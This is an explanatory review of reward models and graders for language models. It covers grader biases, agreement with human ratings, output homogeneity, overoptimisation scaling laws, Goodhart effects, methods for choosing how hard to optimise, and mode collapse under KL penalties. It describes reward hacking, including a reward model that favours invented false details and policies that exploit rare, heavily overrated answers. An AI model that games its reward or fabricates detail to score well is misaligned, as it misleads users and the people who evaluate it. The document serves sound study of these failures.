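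The largest effect came from a follow-up test. On questions about plausible but made-up events, the search had suggested that the reward model favours a short, uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference for invented detail, so they wrote that attribute by hand and tested it separately. Adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the version with the false details only 15.6% of the time.

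### What a bias does to the accepted range

A bias towards triple spaces does not exclude any kind of content, because any essay can have them, whatever its style or viewpoint. A bias towards invented detail works against one kind of answer, the honest reply that no such event seems to have taken place. A grader with this bias could reject that reply while accepting many different fabrications, so the range of accepted answers might be wider than before and still not include the best one.

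An average difference also doesn't show how consistent a preference is. If $R(A)$ is 0.4, the reward model might add 0.4 to every answer with the attribute, or add 2 to some and subtract 1 from others. The average also depends on the prompts. In a preliminary check of seven kinds of formatting, Wang and colleagues found that the reward model favoured only bold text on a broad mix of 512 prompts, but also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides, where people may want them.

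A bias in the reward model also doesn't have to appear in the models trained on it. The researchers point out that some of the attributes they found may be very unlike anything the original model would write. If a policy never puts three spaces between words, the reward model can't reward it for doing so.

The search also has a blind spot that is important for the question of range. To see what it would miss, the researchers planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step proposed them. It did best when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others did not. A prejudice against a kind of answer that none of the sampled models ever writes would therefore be hard to find, although later rounds might reach it through variations. (The whole study covers one reward model, and on 13 of the 20 topics nothing survived, which could mean either that there was little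 to find or that the search missed it.)

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

There are too many possible answers of ordinary length to test every one on a grader. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) therefore limited answers to a single token, which is a word or word fragment. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty on the original RewardBench.

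In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.56, and versions of "wonder", "hope" and "joy" scored nearly as high. Words for murder and rape scored about −9.5. But "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31, and "blacks" was also near the bottom. Christian and colleagues found that references to several identity groups, including Jews and gay people, scored low, and suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. A reward model trained on data where such words appear mostly in hateful text could learn to penalise the words themselves.

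The ten reward models ranked the tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. If graders each favour a narrow but different range of answers, models trained on different graders need not all converge on similar answers. The reward models did share some tendencies, such as overvaluing frequent tokens, which resembles typicality bias (a preference for familiar text). They also separated high-scoring tokens from each other more sharply than low-scoring ones. If the same holds for longer answers, differences between good answers would influence training more than differences between bad ones.

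A grader is too narrow only if it rejects responses that people consider just as good as the ones it accepts, so testing for narrowness requires human ratings. Counting the accepted tokens would not show it, because most of a vocabulary is word fragments, bits of computer code and punctuation, and a good grader should reject nearly all of it as an answer to this question.

### Do graders agree with people about alternative answers?

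The largest set of such ratings comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a short advertisement or a motto, and collected 15 model-written responses to each. For each of the 750 responses, 25 people gave a rating from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. In a separate task, 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of responses. In all, 2,296 annotators took part, so the ratings do not depend on the taste of a small team.

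Six reward models and two prompted judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, then scored the same responses. Each judge scored them twice, once using a rubric for overall quality and once using a rubric for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Jiang and colleagues computed the correlation between each grader's scores and the average human rating, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

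Even on the full set, agreement with people's ratings was weak, with an average correlation of 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Giving higher scores to responses with lower perplexity matched people's ratings slightly better on average than the models built for grading did, with a correlation of 0.36.

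The researchers then looked at responses that people rated about equally and responses people disagreed about. They tried several ways of choosing each subset, so the table gives ranges.

| Responses included | Reward models | Prompted judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 40% most similar in rating, chosen within each prompt | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| The 40% most similar in rating, chosen across all prompts | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
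| The 30 responses with the most disagreement | about 0 to 0.38 | 0.07 to 0.32 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that graders are less well calibrated on these responses. They say this is because reward models have not learned that several different answers can all be good. In their view, the models therefore give substantially different scores to responses that people value equally, which produces "a narrow notion" of quality. The correlations are poor evidence for this explanation, though it could well be true.

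### Why the correlations cannot settle it

Selecting responses with similar ratings lowers the correlation automatically. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among adults in general and much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The same thing happens to a grader when researchers remove the best and worst responses. Suppose a grader's errors are equally large for every response. If the original correlation is $\rho$ and the selection shrinks the spread of human ratings to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the new correlation is

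$$\rho'=\frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}.$$

If the ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 40% shrinks their standard deviation to about 0.30 of its original value. With $\rho=0.33$, the formula then gives 0.10, the low end of the 0.10 to 0.16 that the reward models achieved. Keeping the middle 80% gives 0.23, where the paper reports 0.18 to 0.25. This is a rough check, because real ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 do not follow a bell curve exactly. Still, a grader that was no worse on similar responses than on others would show about the drop the researchers observed.

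In the extreme case, the method would count against even an ideal grader. If people value a set of responses equally, the average ratings differ only because of chance in who rated which response, and no grader could predict those differences. With 25 ratings per response and a standard deviation of 1 point, chance typically shifts each average by about 0.2 points.

The drop nearly disappears for the reward models when the researchers choose similar responses within each prompt, which is closer to the case of interest, where a grader chooses between answers to the same question. This does not prove that the graders work well, however, because the correlations appear to pool all 50 prompts. If they do, a grader could still get a decent correlation by recognising that the responses to some prompts are better than the responses to others.

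With only 30 disputed responses, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.19, so most of the range from 0 to 0.38 could be chance. One of the six ways of measuring disagreement gave a correlation of 0.38 for the reward models, higher than on the full set. Disagreement also tends to pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, it averages 3, the same as a response that everyone finds mediocre.

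Correlations also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would make the gaps between responses ten times as large in training but leave every correlation unchanged. Two graders can have the same correlation with human ratings even if one scores equally good answers 0.01 apart and the other scores them 3 points apart, and only the second has a narrow accepted range.

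### How alike are the outputs?

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its results about what models write. To measure output diversity, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

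$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Fifty responses to one prompt form 1,225 pairs, and the average value over those pairs measures how similar the responses are.

Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 100 prompts. The average similarity within one model's responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's model Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Responses paired at random across prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

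That comparison makes 0.8 look very high partly because almost any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to two unrelated questions. Answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison. Using responses shared by the original researchers, they looked for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find these pairs, they had a language model label the main idea of each response on 15 prompts, and used a clustering algorithm to group the embeddings on all 50. The typical similarity of pairs with different ideas was 0.70 under the labels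 and 0.72 under the clustering, compared with 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8.

So a similarity above 0.8 does not show that two responses express the same idea. But the stricter comparison still shows some convergence. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline also consists entirely of model-written text. If all models share a house style, the baseline includes it, and the comparison will understate how much they have in common.

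Another result in *Artificial Hivemind* has a similar problem. For each prompt, the researchers pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar came from about 8 models. If each model answered in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22. Eight is between the two, and nobody has measured what 25 human writers would produce.

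### Counting kinds of answer

An alternative to embeddings is to sort responses into kinds and count them. A plain count treats a kind that appears once the same as a kind that appears 500 times, so researchers often use the effective number of kinds, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of responses of kind $k$, then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right).$$

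When four kinds of metaphor are equally common, the exponential of the entropy is exactly 4. If 80% of the metaphors are rivers, 10% are thieves and 10% are glaciers, the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8+2\times 0.1\ln 0.1)=0.179+0.461=0.639$. Its exponential is 1.9, so the three kinds give about as much variety as two equally common kinds. Two kinds with shares of 66% and 34% also give 1.9, so it helps to report the share of the most common kind as well.

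Schaeffer and colleagues applied this measure to the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new responses from 15 models, mostly newer ones, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These shares add up to more than 100% because some responses gave several metaphors. The effective number of kinds was 6.2 over all the comparisons, but only 1.9 among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor.

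The two-group description therefore looks wrong, and the responses are even more concentrated than it suggested. The river appeared in 90% of the responses that the original researchers had shared, and weaving in only 3%. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is not typical.

To judge whether 80% is too high, we would need to know how often people would compare time to a river, a comparison at least as old as Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human metaphors through crowdsourcing, but they excluded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

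The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers tried different ways of asking for more originality, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable responses to about 35% with the most effective wordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The models could evidently write less typical metaphors when asked, so their usual answers do not show their full range.

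The reanalysis disputes the metaphor example, the similarity baseline and the claim that the remedy has to come from changes in training. It does not address the human ratings or their correlations with reward models and judges, though the separate objections about restricted range and sample size still apply to those results. Neither paper traces the river metaphors to a grader. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention the original training text, memorisation and alignment training as possibilities.

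### The comparison that would answer the question

A direct test would compare a grader's scores for answers that people value equally but that differ in style, viewpoint or approach. The experiment in which researchers rewrote harmful answers as stories had roughly this design, but it was about harm rather than quality.

Showing that people value two answers equally takes many ratings. If each answer gets 25 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.28, so a real gap of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Comparing kinds of answer over many prompts is more practical. If writers answered each of 50 prompts with both a story and a plain explanation, and 25 people rated each answer, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.04. This treats the ratings as independent, which is optimistic.

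The grader would need to score several answers of each kind. Otherwise a gap might only reflect the particular answer someone wrote. Reward scores have no natural unit, so the gap would also need to be compared with something, such as the difference in score between answers that people rate a full point apart. If that difference is 2.0 and stories score 0.1 lower than equally good explanations, the grader scores the two kinds almost equally. If stories score 1.5 lower, training against the grader would penalise a story about as heavily as a drop of three-quarters of a point in quality.

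A preference for one viewpoint is harder to test for than a preference for one style. Two opposed political essays could both average 3 because half the readers love each one and the other half dislike it. A grader that gives both essays a 3 matches the average, though hardly any reader would have given either essay that score. For such prompts, it would make sense to match the whole distribution of ratings and to check whether the grader's scores are closer to one group's ratings than to another's.

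A first test could use the ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected, comparing the scores that reward models give to responses to the same prompt with nearly equal average ratings. But language models wrote all 750 responses, so the set may contain few of the unusual answers that a narrow grader would score low. Rewriting answers into other styles and approaches, as Wang and colleagues did for single attributes, could supply some, provided that people rather than another language model judged whether the rewritten versions were equally good.

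## Why can true quality stall or fall while the grader's score rises?

Keeping the highest-scoring answer selects for quality, but it also selects for answers that the grader overrates. This happens even with a grader that has no systematic bias at all. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality:

$$\tilde r = r^* + e$$

Suppose also that quality and error each follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner of best-of-100 sampling therefore scores on average $2.51\times1.41\,\sigma$, or about $3.5\sigma$, above the mean.

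Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's true quality is therefore only about $1.8\sigma$ above average, and the rest of its lead is error in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version for bell curves with different variances:

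$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid \tilde r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;\tilde r$$

If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the winner's lead would be real. With equal variances, the gap between score and quality widens as the number of draws grows:

| Draws | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.2\sigma$ | $1.1\sigma$ |
| 100 | $3.5\sigma$ | $1.8\sigma$ |
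| 1,000 | $4.6\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $5.4\sigma$ | $2.7\sigma$ |

Progress is slow because the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N. But true quality still rises in every row. Independent bell-curve errors cause the score to overstate true quality, but they never make further selection harmful, so any fall in true quality must have another cause.

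### How a good grader can pick the worst answer

Errors can do more damage when they are concentrated on bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

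This grader looks good on the model's ordinary output. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, and when two draws differ, it scores the worse one higher only 7.5% of the time. But C has the highest score, so best-of-N returns C whenever C is among the N draws, which happens with probability $1-0.98^N$.

Average true quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because four draws usually include an A and rarely a C. With 19 draws it is below 0.74, and with 100 it is 0.47. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.64. A test on ordinary outputs would hardly detect the problem, because only one answer in fifty is a C.

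### The laws of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Tracing the curve with human ratings would have taken a great many labels, so, like Aouad and colleagues later, they used a fixed reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

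They wrote their results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how fast they erode. Both depend on the grader and the method, and the gains generally eroded more smoothly and slowly with larger reward models. The formulas are empirical fits without a derivation. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

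For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score $d-0.2d^2$ is highest at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Setting $\log N-(N-1)/N$ equal to 6.25 gives about 1,400 draws. The score there is 1.25, compared with 1.18 for 100 draws and 1.16 for 60,000. With these coefficients the peak is so flat that stopping at 100 draws achieves 94% of the possible gain with 7% of the computation.

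Such smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 gave the right answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a tornado, which the small grader scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 gave a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the decline reversed on this riddle.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Adding a KL penalty to the training acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

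They attribute the part of the loss that appears from the start to selecting answers partly for noise in their scores, and the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the grader's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the grader may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Some training methods skip the separate grader and adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in three such methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. When they allowed the policy to move far from the original, quality often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then fell. Both the reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted their data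 well, so the hump is better established than either exact equation.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that graders trained on more comparisons gave better results, without finding a clean rule for how much better. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has an independent true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Developers have $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by at most $K$ nats. The average gain in true quality then satisfies

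$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and keeps the smaller bound.

1. *The KL budget.* Before anyone uses the comparisons, the policy's choice is unrelated to quality, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality limits how far $K$ nats can shift an average: for any $t>0$, the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The choice $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes this as small as possible and gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
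2. *The data.* $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers it has information on, and the usual bound on a maximum gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to a typical prompt. Then $2pM$ is 6,000 and its logarithm is 8.7, so the data limit the gain to $4.2\sigma$. A budget of 4 nats would lower the limit to $2.8\sigma$, while a budget above 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 draws in best-of-N, would not raise it past $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data limit only to $4.7\sigma$.

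Aouad and colleagues also show that the upper bound is roughly the right size. Developers could rank a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by comparing every pair in it, and achieve a gain that approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when both the budget and the data are very large. In that limit, this expression and the upper bound differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the example, though, the expression comes to only $2.0\sigma$, less than half of the upper bound.

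The theory makes a strong assumption that answers have independent qualities, whereas real graders generalise. After many comparisons in which the clearer answer wins, a reward model can score a clear answer it has never seen. Only $p$ represents this kind of generalisation in the theory.

To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers trained small graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each grader, they found the number of draws at which the 70-billion-parameter gold model's average score peaked on 128 new prompts, and fitted curves to those peaks. The table covers best-of-N with the smallest graders (0.6 billion parameters) and gives each curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that it accounts for.

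| Curve fitted to the peak | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt M$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the larger graders with exact labels. The two fits were indistinguishable for the smallest graders, as expected, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is nearly linear in $\log M$.

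So the experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic returns to data. They provide less evidence for the rest of the formula, because each curve had two free parameters and the researchers did not estimate $p$. The gold scores for individual prompts were also not quite bell-shaped. In four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

### A ceiling is not a decline

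The formula of Aouad and colleagues gives only an upper limit on quality. That limit flattens when $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, but a policy's actual quality could level off, fall steadily or never improve beneath it.

In the construction for the matching lower bound, the grader scores each answer at its expected quality given the data. Maximising that score also maximises expected true quality, so a bigger budget cannot cause a decline. Declines occur when a grader makes wrong inferences from its data or applies the data where it does not hold, and the upper bound does not describe how these errors arise.

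*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model became less accurate when trained against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but by the end of training, accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points on a larger set of 320 questions. Of the 145 answers that changed between correct and incorrect, 141 had been correct before training.

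The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. If this were the divergence over whole answers, it would be too small to explain the drop, because a divergence of $K$ nats can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, here 6 percentage points. The figure is probably a per-token average, which would make the divergence over a full answer far larger. A "safe" KL limit from one study can therefore mean something different in another, depending on whether KL is measured per token or per answer.

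### Rare but enormous errors

The calculations so far mostly assume bell-curve errors, which are almost never very large. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit then doesn't bound the proxy score, because for any heavy-tailed score, any target and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

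The trick is to produce absurdly overrated answers very occasionally. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that instead produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15. The KL cost is roughly

$$0.01\times\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}\approx0.16\ \text{nats}.$$

Producing errors above a million in one answer per 100,000 also adds about 15 and takes only 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the same increase would take at least 150 nats. At least 99% of the answers are unchanged, so true quality has hardly changed, which makes this a stall rather than a decline.

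The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. Scores for 16,000 ordinary generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. More powerful searches might find better sequences, and other kinds of reward may be naturally heavy-tailed, as the paper says trading profits are.

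Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues observed declines in true quality, most likely because real errors are not independent of quality, as with answer C.

Even a grader that is right on average at every level of quality can fail for this reason. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a standard bell curve and the grader makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average. Demanding ever higher scores selects ordinary answers whose errors inflate their scores, because outstanding answers are even rarer. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0, but it appears to be 1, because answers at the upper edge of the error-prone range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. Either way, expected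 quality stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between quality and error more generally. If the two are jointly bell-shaped, correlated or not, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score. It may rise or fall as selection gets stricter, but a rise followed by a fall requires some other kind of dependence. They also construct a case in which large errors go with low quality and selection drives quality to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this collapse faster, so checking the tail alone is not enough.

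Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise unlikely answers more heavily than KL divergence does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A policy that produces the one-in-a-billion errors 1% of the time diverges by about 11.5 nats by this measure, and the policy with errors above a million diverges by about 18.4. The more extreme policy now has the larger divergence, whereas its KL divergence was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the expected score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The LessWrong post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* suggests capping the factor by which any action can become more likely. Best-of-N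 already has such a cap, since it cannot make any answer more than $N$ times as probable. Neither kind of limit fixes a bad grader, and answer C beats the others by only a small margin, with no heavy tail involved.

### Choosing when to stop

If moderate optimisation helps and strong optimisation hurts, developers need a way to find the turning point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this premise, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe when information about the true objective is limited, but there is always a proxy that improves outcomes if the optimiser is weak enough.

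*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes hedging, a method for choosing $N$ in best-of-N that leaves the policy and the grader unchanged.

1. Generate answers with the original model, score them with the grader and replace each score with its rank $u$, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Obtain true-quality scores for the same answers and estimate $q(u)$, the average quality at each rank.
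3. Calculate the expected quality of best-of-N. The highest of $N$ random ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so
$$f(N)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$
4. Find the $N$ at which $f$ stops rising, by solving
$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0.$$

For example, let $q(u)=u-0.5u^{20}$. Quality rises with rank to 0.84 at about the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 for the highest-scoring answers. The integral is $f(N)=N/(N+1)-0.5N/(N+20)$, which peaks at 8 draws. Expected quality is 0.48 with one draw, 0.75 with 8 and 0.57 with 100.

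Khalaf and colleagues also apply the idea to soft best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde r}$. With $\lambda=0$ the score has no influence, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. The best $\lambda$ makes true quality and rank uncorrelated among the selected answers. In a synthetic test, the researchers made the grader wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 draws, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave around 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. In more realistic tests with small trained graders, tuning $\lambda$ found the peak in true quality where there was one. Where the grader's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was no optimisation.

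They state as a theorem that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which would make the solution in step 4 unique. This is too strong. If we add $0.3u^{1000}$ to the example, quality recovers sharply in roughly the top 0.1% of ranks. Expected quality still peaks at 8 draws and falls to about 0.59 near 180, but it eventually climbs towards 0.8, higher than the first peak. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. The sponge riddle suggests that single prompts can break this condition, so it is worth plotting the whole curve before trusting a solver.

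*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can be optimal with the right $N$ if the original model produces good answers often enough, but that a large $N$ leads to reward hacking. It proposes an alternative that treats uncertain scores pessimistically and rejects some high-scoring candidates. This method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

Hedging requires a sample of answers from the model that will be used, each with a grader score and a true-quality score. The true-quality scores could come from people or from a stronger grader that is too expensive to run on every draw. Sampling answers at random is inefficient because best-of-N usually picks from the top $1/N$ of ranks. Best-of-1,000 finds its winner in the top 0.1% of ranks 63% of the time, but 200 randomly chosen answers would include, on average, only 0.2 from that range. Developers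 should instead label many high-ranking answers and reweight them. Khalaf and colleagues describe the calibration as a one-time step, but $q(u)$ is specific to one grader, one model and one mix of prompts, and a change in any of these can move the peak.

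## Why do outputs become alike when a grader's score is maximised?

A policy can lose nearly all its variety even if its grader is perfect. Suppose a thief is a slightly better metaphor for time than a river or a glacier, and a grader correctly scores it 2.0 and the others 1.9. A policy that always uses the thief averages 2.0, while one that uses all three equally often averages 1.93. Training that maximises the average score will favour the first policy, because the grader scores each response separately and repeating a metaphor doesn't lower its score.

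When a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of response, researchers call it mode collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best policy under reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response.

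### The target that a KL penalty sets

With a KL penalty, training for a single prompt maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Three steps give the best possible policy.

1. Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:
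$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$.
3. Substitute this for $r(y)$ in $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves
$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so the unique optimum is $\pi^*$, where the remaining divergence is zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, study how varied this optimum is by comparing two responses:

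$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.1, the odds at the optimum depend on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | Odds in favour of the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 (52.5% against 47.5%) |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 (73% against 27%) |
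| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.1 means people would choose the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time, which is the split in the first row. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate this preference, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting.

If two responses have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's imbalance between them. A model that wrote the river 80 times as often as the glacier before training would still do so at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if every high-scoring response is likely, so they treat this as a failure too, even though training has not made the imbalance worse.

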